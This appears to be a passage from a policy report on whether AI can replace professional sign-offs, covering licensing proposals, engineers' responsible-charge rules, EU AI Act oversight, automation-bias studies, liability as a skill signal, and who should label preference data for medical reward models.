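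A regulator following this approach might authorise software to renew blood pressure prescriptions for stable adults. The authorisation would cover that function, and the company would have to keep showing that the software performs well, but neither the company nor the software would become a practitioner.

The second document, a liability brief, bases responsibility on each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers are responsible for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. A named prescriber in Utah who never saw the case could not have exercised any judgment, so under the brief Doctronic would presumably be responsible for a bad renewal. The Cicero bill would assign liability similarly.

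The two approaches differ more on status. The bill confines companies to the uses they have validated, which is close to authorising a function. But it also makes the company a health care provider with its own relationship to the patient, bars insurers from refusing to pay solely because an AI provided the care, and stops medical boards from restricting clinicians' lawful reliance on AI. Under American Medical Association (AMA) policy, a qualified human should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene in medical decisions. *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces a further AMA policy, from November, that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The association's members have an obvious interest in that position, since the bill would let software do some of their work.

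### Other proposals to license or register AI

Some researchers would license the AI system itself. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal modelled on clinician training. Technical tests of predefined skills would replace the degree and board examinations, and a supervised pilot would replace clinical training. State medical boards could handle discipline, with a federal body to harmonise standards. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* describes a related plan for Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. These plans address competence well. A medical board could retest or suspend a system, but its other tools, such as reprimands and hearings, are designed for people.

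A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change the federal definition that Utah cannot waive. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The law would then no longer require a named physician on a renewal, but the bill does not specify who would be accountable for a bad renewal.

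Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for the agent. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose a register in which each AI system is a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal terms would set the limits of the system's authority, and software would check each action against those terms and the law in force at the time.

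The register would list AI systems as objects. This would help with versions and copies, because an investigator could trace an action to a registered system and the person behind it, but the system still could not sign off. If a legislature instead made registered systems legal persons, companies might argue that software satisfies laws that require a person but do not mention technology, even though nobody had amended them. Illinois, for example, will require a person to make or review decisions to downcode medical bills.

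### What a legislature could remove

Legal definitions are the easiest obstacle to remove, provided the right legislature acts. A US state can rewrite its own licensing laws, but only Congress can change the federal rule on who may prescribe. An EU country cannot on its own drop the Qualified Person requirement or let a model become a signatory under eIDAS.

Legislators could also replace most of what sanctions do by requiring companies to hold licences that the state can revoke, carry enough insurance to cover a fault that affects thousands of people, and pay uncapped damages. They could replace the signer's power to refuse by requiring a named manager with authority to switch the system off, as under Britain's Senior Managers regime. That manager could stop a faulty system but would seldom be able to stop a single bad decision.

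A statute cannot create a person who made the decision and can later explain it. A law like the Cicero bill would therefore replace the sign-off with a licensed company and a test record, rather than let a model give one. A patient might lose little when the decision is a routine renewal of blood pressure medication, especially if the alternative is a physician who only glances at each request. The loss would be greater for a company's accounts or a lawyer's statement to a court, where the heaviest penalties depend on what the signer knew.

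## How much review a sign-off needs and whether it catches errors

A human signature protects patients and clients only if the signer looks closely enough to find mistakes. An EU Qualified Person may rely on colleagues' checks. Cigna's medical directors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. US engineers face the strictest rule, because they generally may not seal a design they first saw when it was finished.

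### Responsible charge

The National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement *Responsible Charge* quotes the profession's model law, which defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. The society adds that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not meet the definition.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, drafts model rules that states can adopt. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) set four conditions for responsible charge, and the engineer must meet and document all of them:

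- The client makes the request directly to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervises the preparation of the documents and has input before they are complete.
- The engineer reviews the final documents.
- The engineer has the authority to make any necessary changes, and makes them.

An engineer who seals a stranger's finished plans commits a disciplinary offence even if the plans are sound, because the seal falsely certifies that the engineer did the work or directed it. The rule also stops unlicensed firms from selling engineering and paying a licence holder for the stamp. It has a technical purpose too, since drawings show the size of a beam but may not show which soil report the designer ignored or which loads they assumed. An engineer who was involved from the start is more likely to know.

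### What the boards say about AI

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other software. Engineers should review its outputs for completeness and accuracy, and may not use it to take on work they aren't already competent to do. The board concluded that its existing rules were adequate. If AI is only a tool, its drawings are presumably the engineer's own work, so the question of whether the engineer supervised it doesn't arise. Florida's regulators seem less confident in their existing rules. The executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers wrote in October 2025 that AI and other digital changes were altering engineering in ways the state's framework "wasn't built to handle".

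The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires engineers to control the data that goes into the model, supervise work in progress as well as the final product, and be able to reproduce the output without AI. Engineers should also keep records of inputs, outputs and checks to prove that they were in charge.

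NCEES adopted a position statement in 2025 that falls between the two. It requires independent checks of AI outputs before use, and clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed the statement on to licence holders but noted that it was not part of Idaho law. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) similarly advises engineers to treat AI outputs as preliminary and their own authority to sign off as personal.

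#### The ethics board's test case

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from the society's ethics board, applies these ideas to an environmental engineer who used AI for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans to modify groundwater infrastructure. The engineer's mentor, who used to review such work, had retired.

The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles and adjusted the wording. The board found that the report remained under the engineer's direction and control, although it faulted the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and leaving out technical citations. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features, and the board concluded that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge.

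The opinion's reasoning is a little awkward because it quotes the society's definition, under which later review isn't enough, yet the two documents differed mainly in how thorough the later review was. The engineer had supplied the data for both. The report is easier to defend on other grounds, since the engineer had observed the site for more than a year and refined the prompts.

The board compares good use of AI to directing an intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept a design only after understanding it. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, uses the same comparison in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). She suggests that firms first use AI for scheduling and correspondence, and learn to control it there before using it on anything they seal.

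### Whether checking a finished design can be direct control

In one version of the Texas footbridge example, the engineer gives an AI model the span, soil data and loads, rejects its first layout because inspectors couldn't reach the joints, and recalculates the main members of the next one. Under the NCEES model rules, that looks like supervision with input before completion. In another version, a contractor brings the engineer finished AI plans and asks for a seal. This doesn't meet the rules' condition about earlier input, however carefully the engineer reads the plans.

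The engineer could still take over the design by redoing the engineering. The model rules allow this when, for example, the original engineer is unavailable or a standard design needs adapting to a site. The successor must perform all the professional services, including calculations and research into building codes, but need not redo the drafting. Florida's statute, *Seals* (Florida Senate, 2024), requires a successor who reuses sealed documents to be able to re-create all of the original work independently. Neither rule mentions AI, but North Carolina's guidelines apply nearly the same test to a model's output. So a check can probably amount to direct control only when it is close to a second design, which saves drafting time but little engineering time.

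A rule about the order of events is also easy to satisfy on paper. A model may finish a set of plans in minutes, before there is anything to supervise. The engineer could then call the result a preliminary draft, ask for one change, and claim to have had input. North Carolina's test is harder to game this way, but it may become impractical if a model searches thousands of layouts, because no engineer could repeat the search. An engineer could still verify the chosen layout with separate calculations, and it would be sensible for boards to accept that.

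Rules published by the New York State Education Department already let engineers seal documents that neither they nor their employees prepared, if they review them thoroughly and keep a written evaluation for at least six years. Failing to do so is unprofessional conduct. The department's *Professional Seals and Signatures* gives examples such as mail-order house plans and a fast-food chain's standard designs, and warns that the engineer may be seen as accepting all responsibility for the work. The list of examples does not include AI plans, but it is not exhaustive. Utah also has a provision for sealing other people's work after a thorough review, according to the text on Counsel Stack, but the work must come from a licensed engineer or architect, which an AI model is not.

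### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many more occupations than engineering rules do and asks less of the person. Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
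- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

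Neither article requires a professional licence. National medical law may require a hospital to use a physician, but a bank can train an employee to oversee its credit-scoring system. NSPE would go further, arguing in another position statement that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should be held to the standards of engineering licensure.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but were postponed by an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new start dates for the part of the Act that contains both articles: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates,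 such as medical devices.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is the right target. Providers have to make this awareness possible, but over-reliance also depends on the deployer's workload and working conditions. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still rely too heavily on the AI when they have 300 files to clear by the evening.

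### What the trials found

A trial in Pakistan suggests that errors in AI advice can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports on 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73 percent on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the other group, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

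The trial was small and used written cases, which carry no risk to a patient. It also compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. But many physicians evidently followed the bad advice even though they were free to ignore it, as Article 14 would require.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists who graded mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced readers chose the correct grade about 80 percent of the time and the most experienced about 82 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 percent.

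#### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 patients to 22.4 percent of 648.

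A drop of six percentage points is large, but this was an observational study, and something else may have caused it. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. *The Institutional Window* notes that other researchers have disputed the causal interpretation and that the paper carries a correction. The decline is plausible, but this study alone does not establish it.

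#### The mammography trial

The best evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

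Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, without producing more false alarms. The totals include cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, so they count many of the cancers that screening missed. These later cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do with AI.

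The Swedish trial is much stronger evidence than six written cases, but it measured the results of the whole arrangement, in which the software was usually helpful. Qazi and Dratsch tested whether people would catch planted errors. A team can detect more cancers overall even if its radiologists seldom notice when the software is wrong. The software in the trial also directed the radiologists' attention, and a radiologist still looked at every image, which is quite different from approving a finished decision.

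Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better than the people, adding a person tended to lower performance. Many of the experiments used AI systems that have since been surpassed, so AI probably outperforms people at more tasks today.

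### How many errors get through

Suppose a model drafts N decisions, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of errors that get through is:

N × e × (1 − c)

The catch rate depends on time. As an illustration, assume that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a case catches this share of errors:

c = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−t/4))

In this formula, the e inside the brackets is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The first few minutes of review help most, but the reviewer will miss one error in ten however long they look, such as an invented citation that reads like a real one. With 1,200 decisions a week and an error rate of 5 percent, there are 60 errors a week to find.

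| Review | Reviewer hours per week | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds per case | 0.4 | Fewer than 1 | About 60 |
| 2 minutes per case | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| 10 minutes per case | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 minutes per case | 400 | 54 | 6 |
| 20 minutes on the riskiest tenth only | 40 | 43 | 17 |

One full-time reviewer who gives every case two minutes misses most of the errors. Five reviewers would cut the number missed to 10, and another five would catch only about four more. The last row assumes the model can pick out 120 cases that contain 48 of the 60 errors. The single reviewer then does more than twice as well, but nobody reviews the cases with the other 12 errors. A law that requires a clinician to decide every case would not allow this arrangement, even where it is safer than a quick look at every case.

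If a better model makes errors in only 1 percent of cases, or 12 a week, and the reviewers trust it so much that they catch none, all 12 get through. That is far fewer than 39, but slightly more than the 10 that got through when five people read the weaker model's work carefully. Whether a better model makes up for worse review therefore depends on how good the review was before.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly change 2 percent of the correct decisions, they would add about 23 errors a week with the weaker model, more than the 21 they would catch at two minutes per case. With the better model they would add about 24, twice as many as the model made. To know whether review helps, an employer has to measure both the errors reviewers miss and the errors they add, for example by slipping cases with known answers into the queue. Agreement rates like those from Utah can't separate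 the two, because a reviewer who agrees may be right or may be careless.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot, so the policies give little protection. They also make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system, because the agency can point to the human in charge, and they shift blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who operates it.

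Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that people can do the oversight the agencies propose. The public would then review each agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval.

Some researchers accept the evidence but think oversight can be made to work. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can be effective if they have sufficient power to change the outcome, sufficient understanding of the situation, control over their own behaviour, and suitable intentions. The naviHealth reviewer who allegedly faced discipline for departing from a prediction would lack sufficient power to change the outcome. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers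 will fail, as democracies do with officials. His principles include collective decisions and limited terms.

A defender of professional sign-offs could also say that the policies Green criticises concern government decisions. Many of the officials involved have no licence to lose and little power to stop a project, whereas an engineer has a licence and can refuse to sign. The defender could add that a signature establishes who is answerable, whether or not it catches errors. But these arguments are weak if the signer had no realistic chance of finding the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

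The Swedish trial fits Green's proposal rather well, because researchers tested a particular division of labour and measured the results. The EU's draft Annex 22 goes partway towards this, as it would have drug manufacturers monitor their reviewers' consistency. Most of the sign-off laws in the earlier cases don't require such evidence.

### Liability as a signal of skill

Clients usually can't try out an engineer or an auditor before hiring one, and polished work is no longer good evidence of skill. *The Institutional Window* cites a study of an online labour market where written applications lost almost all their power to predict successful work after language models arrived.

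Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, develops his idea that professionals can reveal their skill by promising to pay for the AI errors they miss. Suppose the AI fails on 5 percent of jobs, the client can prove half of the failures that nobody catches, and the promised payment is $100,000. A firm that catches 80 percent of the failures expects to pay:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500 per job

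A firm whose staff have lost the skill and catch only 30 percent of errors expects to pay $1,750. If clients will pay $1,000 extra for a job with the promise, only the skilled firm profits from offering it.

If only half of the failures can be proved, a client needs a promised payment of about twice the loss to break even on average. Courts in Britain and the United States may refuse to enforce such a payment because they consider it a penalty. *The Institutional Window* tests ten combinations of occupation and common-law setting and finds that the client could be fully compensated in only two, British software development and British auditing. In the other eight, firms would do better to make failures easier to prove, for instance by keeping detailed logs.

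#### Why better AI makes skill harder to keep

The same paper contains a less comfortable result. In its model, people keep their skill only by working through cases in which the AI fails. The share of cases they must work on to stay equally skilled is:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ determines how fast people learn from failures, and γ determines how fast they forget. If φ and γ are equal, people must work on about 91 percent of cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and about 99 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. A more reliable model gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice, but paying for that practice also becomes harder to justify.

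The result depends heavily on assuming that real failures are the only way to learn. Airlines train pilots for rare emergencies in simulators, and airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags to keep screeners alert. A hospital or engineering firm could plant errors in the same way, at a much lower cost than doing nine-tenths of the work by hand.

#### What insurance does to the signal

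Professionals usually insure against large claims, which can make the promise a weaker signal of skill. Suppose both firms insure 90 percent of the $100,000 promise, and the insurer charges them the same premium because it can't tell which is skilled. The difference between their expected costs then falls from $1,250 per job to $125, so the unskilled firm can copy the promise much more cheaply. The skilled firm also has less reason to pay to maintain its skill.

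An insurer that inspects staffing and training records can restore the difference. If it learns each firm's true skill half the time and otherwise charges a common premium, the difference rises to about $690, assuming the insurer adds no profit margin. If it always learns the firm's true skill, the difference returns to the full $1,250. In Bauer's model, a given promise separates good firms from bad ones over a certain range of jobs, and extra insurance capacity without inspection can move that range towards larger jobs but not widen it.

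Some insurers began offering large policies specifically for AI liability in 2025 and 2026, while general liability policies began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. On this account, it matters more whether the new policies involve any inspection of human skill than how much they cover.

Bauer's numbers come from illustrative scenarios and rough calibration, and nobody has yet tested whether such promises predict who catches errors. He discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy. The mechanism is still a useful addition to licensing, because a promise to pay depends on what someone can do now rather than on an examination they passed years ago. It may be temporary, because clients would have little need for the promise if insurers published their inspection results.

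## Who may supply preference judgments

Sign-off laws determine who may approve a model's output, but none of the sign-off rules in the earlier cases requires a licence to supply the preference judgments that train the model, or to label training data in general. Neither do the EU AI Act's data rules, the EU's draft Annex 22 or the FDA's draft recommendations for medical devices. Developers often have good reasons to use experts anyway, and a company that trains a model on its signers' corrections is already using experts' judgments.

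### What the law requires of labellers

Sign-off rules apply to outputs rather than to training, so a developer in Texas may pay students to compare two answers to an invented patient's question, or may have another model compare them.

The position changes if the patient is real and the judgment takes effect. Suppose an insurer's physician picks the better of two draft decisions on an actual request, and the insurer sends it out. If the chosen draft is a denial, the physician has made a reserved decision and needs a licence. The licence requirement comes from the denial, whether or not the insurer also keeps the choice as training data.

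#### Data governance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates labels directly, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to manage their training, validation and testing data to suit the system's purpose. This includes annotation and labelling, assumptions about what the data measure, and checks for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. *Recital 67*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, applies the same standard to the labels.

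Article 10 does not require labellers to hold any credential. Still, a company that used untrained staff to label chest X-rays would struggle to show that it had kept errors to a minimum. The right expert is much less obvious for a system that sorts job applications.

Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Technical standards may make them more specific. A developer that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management. A later standard on data could specify who should label what.

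#### Reference standards for medical devices

A reference standard is the set of answers treated as correct when measuring a system's accuracy. For a device that detects tumours, it might consist of three radiologists' readings of each scan, or of biopsy results.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions for users, describe the "criteria/expertise" behind the reference standard for both the development data and the test data. A hospital could then see whether senior specialists or trainees had supplied the reference answers. The guidance does not set a minimum credential, and it does not bind manufacturers.

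The FDA has listed the final version among its lower-priority topics, although *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as "competency-based". Under such an approach, someone has to judge whether a device's free-text answers are competent, so the choice of judges may matter more than it does for a device that only marks tumours.

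#### Labels in medicine factories

The EU's draft Annex 22 is strictest about test data. To verify its test labels, a medicine manufacturer could, for example, have several experts check them independently. The draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data or labels, and says a company that does so should fully justify it. It does not require a Qualified Person to do the labelling.

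Preference judgments are not enough to test whether a model classifies deviations correctly, because an inspector can prefer one of two deviation reports without establishing that either is correct. A company can therefore use AI feedback to improve how a model writes reports, but it still needs experts or laboratory results to test the model's classifications.

### What a mistaken majority does to a reward model

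Even where the law allows anyone to label, poor judgments can do lasting damage. The Bradley-Terry formula described earlier turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

*PrivMedChat* (2026), a paper on training medical chatbots while protecting patients' privacy, gives the usual objective for training a reward model. For each pair of answers, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the answer the labeller chose. Training adjusts the model's scores to minimize the average penalty.

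Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share s of them choose A. The average penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals s, which means:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Say a patient describes chest pain. Answer A sends them to the emergency department, and answer B reassures them in warm, fluent prose. A is correct. As an illustration, suppose 40 percent of laypeople and 90 percent of cardiologists choose it:

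| Who judges | Share choosing A | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 40% | −0.41 |
| Half laypeople, half cardiologists | 65% | +0.62 |
| Cardiologists | 90% | +2.20 |

Wrong labels shrink the gap between the correct answer's score and the wrong one's, and once most labels are wrong, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same laypeople would only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise. In this example, cardiologists have to supply more than a fifth of the judgments before A scores higher.

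The next stage of training can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the best possible result is:

(B's frequency / A's frequency) after training = (B's frequency / A's frequency) before × exp((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.41 in B's favour, the ratio grows nearly sixtyfold. A model that used to write the two answers equally often would write the reassuring one about 98 percent of the time, although only 60 percent of labellers preferred it. Training seldom reaches this optimum, and a real reward model also learns from similar cases, which may correct the mistake or spread it.

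Even when experts supply the preferences, the formula records only which answer won, not how dangerous the loser was. *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer* found that medical models that evaluators often preferred could still have substantial rates of clinically meaningful failures in accuracy and harmfulness. The failures varied by specialty, and overall averages hid them. Developers should therefore ask experts both which answer they prefer and, separately, whether an answer could hurt someone.

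### Sign-off records as training data

Companies that must pay for expert review can get expert labels as a by-product. If a physician changes a model's draft from a 90-day renewal to a 30-day renewal with a blood test, the developer can treat the edited version as preferred to the original. A plain approval or rejection is less informative, because it grades one output without comparing it with another.

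Doctronic, for example, could use its physicians' reviews in Utah to tune its system. Those reviews would then influence later decisions that no physician sees. The physicians are qualified to make such judgments, but they may not know that their review of one patient's prescription renewal could affect other patients' treatment.

The quality of sign-off records depends on the quality of the review. In the earlier example of 1,200 decisions a week, the model got 60 wrong, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each case caught 21 of them. The other 39 are recorded as approved. They make up only about 3 percent of all approvals, so the data look clean, but 65 percent of the labels on the model's errors are wrong. If the errors follow a recognisable pattern, the reward model will learn to favour it. At ten minutes per case, reviewers caught 50 of the 60, so most of the labels on the model's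 errors would be right.

Automation bias makes this worse, because when a reviewer defers to the model, the model's own output becomes training data labeled as expert judgment. The denials that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed in batches would make a large dataset that reflects very little medical judgment, even though physicians signed it.

Health insurers' records also contain few expert judgments on approvals, because insurers can often approve requests without a clinician. A model trained on these records could learn to refuse necessary care less often, but it would learn little about which approvals were mistakes. A company could fix this by asking clinicians to review a random sample of approvals, even though no law requires it.

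A company should also decide in advance which reviews it will train on and which it will keep for testing. Under draft Annex 22, for example, a medicine manufacturer couldn't tune a model on its staff's corrections and then cite the same corrections as proof that the model works.

### How AI judges compare with physicians

The best evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as whether it tells the user to seek emergency care, and a model grades each answer against them. To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians grade a sample of answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion.

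The physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5 percent of cases. OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, and both rates ranged from 55 to 75 percent.

Raw agreement can mislead because the physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77 percent of the time. Researchers therefore use macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well the grader identifies met and unmet criteria. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that always answers "met" scores about 0.44.

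| Grader | Data | AI against physicians | Physicians against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HealthBench | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme |
| Gemma-4-31B | HealthBench | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Several AI graders | 52 HealthBench cases in English | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |

The second row comes from *MeditronFO* (2026), which tested a freely downloadable model, and the third from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapted HealthBench for Japan. Two physicians agreed with each other at 0.756 on the Japanese cases. The rows use somewhat different samples and calculations, so small gaps between them mean little. Together, the results suggest that a good AI grader is roughly as reliable as one physician at applying criteria that physicians wrote.

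That is a narrower ability than choosing the better of two answers without any criteria. AI judges can also disagree with each other. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models from different families grade HealthBench answers, including versions into which another model had inserted errors. The grades for each pair of answers were then compared to see which answer won or whether they tied. All three graders gave the same result for only about 38 percent of pairs, and for 8.8 percent each gave a different one. *MeditronFO* similarly found its grader more lenient than GPT-4.1 on case-specific criteria, by an amount that varied with the type of criterion. A developer who changes judges may therefore change what the trained model learns.

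#### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why the physicians disagreed. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in the labels, differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent, and the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones.

The doctors also disagreed much more when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied. The disagreement rate was 28.0 percent in those cases, compared with 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty and 13.4 percent where medicine itself had no settled answer. A developer may therefore reduce disagreement more by writing fuller cases than by finding more senior doctors.

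In HealthBench, physicians who seemed to be judging within their own specialty agreed no more often than others. The test was weak, though, because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. HealthBench also has no comparison group of nurses, students or laypeople, so it can't show how much a medical licence improves the labels.

In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their original diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Models can be more consistent. In another study they cite, a panel of AI judges was slightly more reliable than clinicians, at 0.47 against 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this to consistency rather than better judgment, which is plausible because a judge can reliably repeat the same mistake.

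#### When the model outperforms its judges

HealthBench Professional, a newer version of the benchmark, contains 525 tasks based on clinicians' own conversations with AI (*InclusionMed*, 2026). At least three physicians reviewed each task (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also had physicians from the relevant specialty write answers, with unlimited time and web access. The best AI system, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher than these physicians, which raises an awkward question about expert labels.

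Physicians can still be useful judges. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, and several physicians who agree on criteria can combine their knowledge. But if a model gives a correct diagnosis that none of the judges would have considered, they may mark it down. In such cases, a later test result or the patient's recovery would be a better label than any expert's preference.

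#### Law and finance

Comparisons of AI judges with lawyers or financial professionals are much rarer. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes two benchmarks for professional work, ProfBench and PRBench, for which experts wrote weighted criteria. PRBench covers law and finance. Expert criteria make grading more transparent, but a person or a model still has to decide whether an answer meets them, and graders reach different results when the criteria are vague.

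The medical figures may not carry over to law or finance. In law, some labels need no professional judgment, since anyone with access to a database can check whether a cited case exists. Judging whether the case supports the argument is harder, and two good lawyers may disagree. In finance, approvals by qualified people can be unreliable labels, given how many faults FINRA's staff found in communications that principals were supposed to have approved. A judge model trained on those approvals would learn from many examples that broke the rules.

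### How to audit an AI judge

A developer who wants to use an AI judge can test it against experts first. Suppose experts label 400 pairs of answers and the AI picks the same answer in 360 of them, or 90 percent. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.029

The true rate of agreement is therefore probably between 87 and 93 percent. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,460 pairs. The margin is much wider for any one topic. If only 40 of the pairs concern drug interactions, 90 percent agreement on those has a margin of about nine points, which is too wide to show that the judge is safe to use on that topic.

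Whether 90 percent agreement with experts is good depends on how accurate the experts are. If each expert is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, two experts will agree on 82 percent of pairs, and a perfect judge will agree with any one of them on only 90 percent. If three experts vote on each pair, the majority is right about 97 percent of the time. A perfect judge would match the majority that often, so a score of 90 percent would reveal real errors. An audit based on one expert per pair can't distinguish an excellent judge from one that shares the expert's mistakes.

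The effect can be large when experts are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation by Chen and colleagues that when experts reproduce the reference labels only 70 percent of the time, an AI's measured agreement can be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

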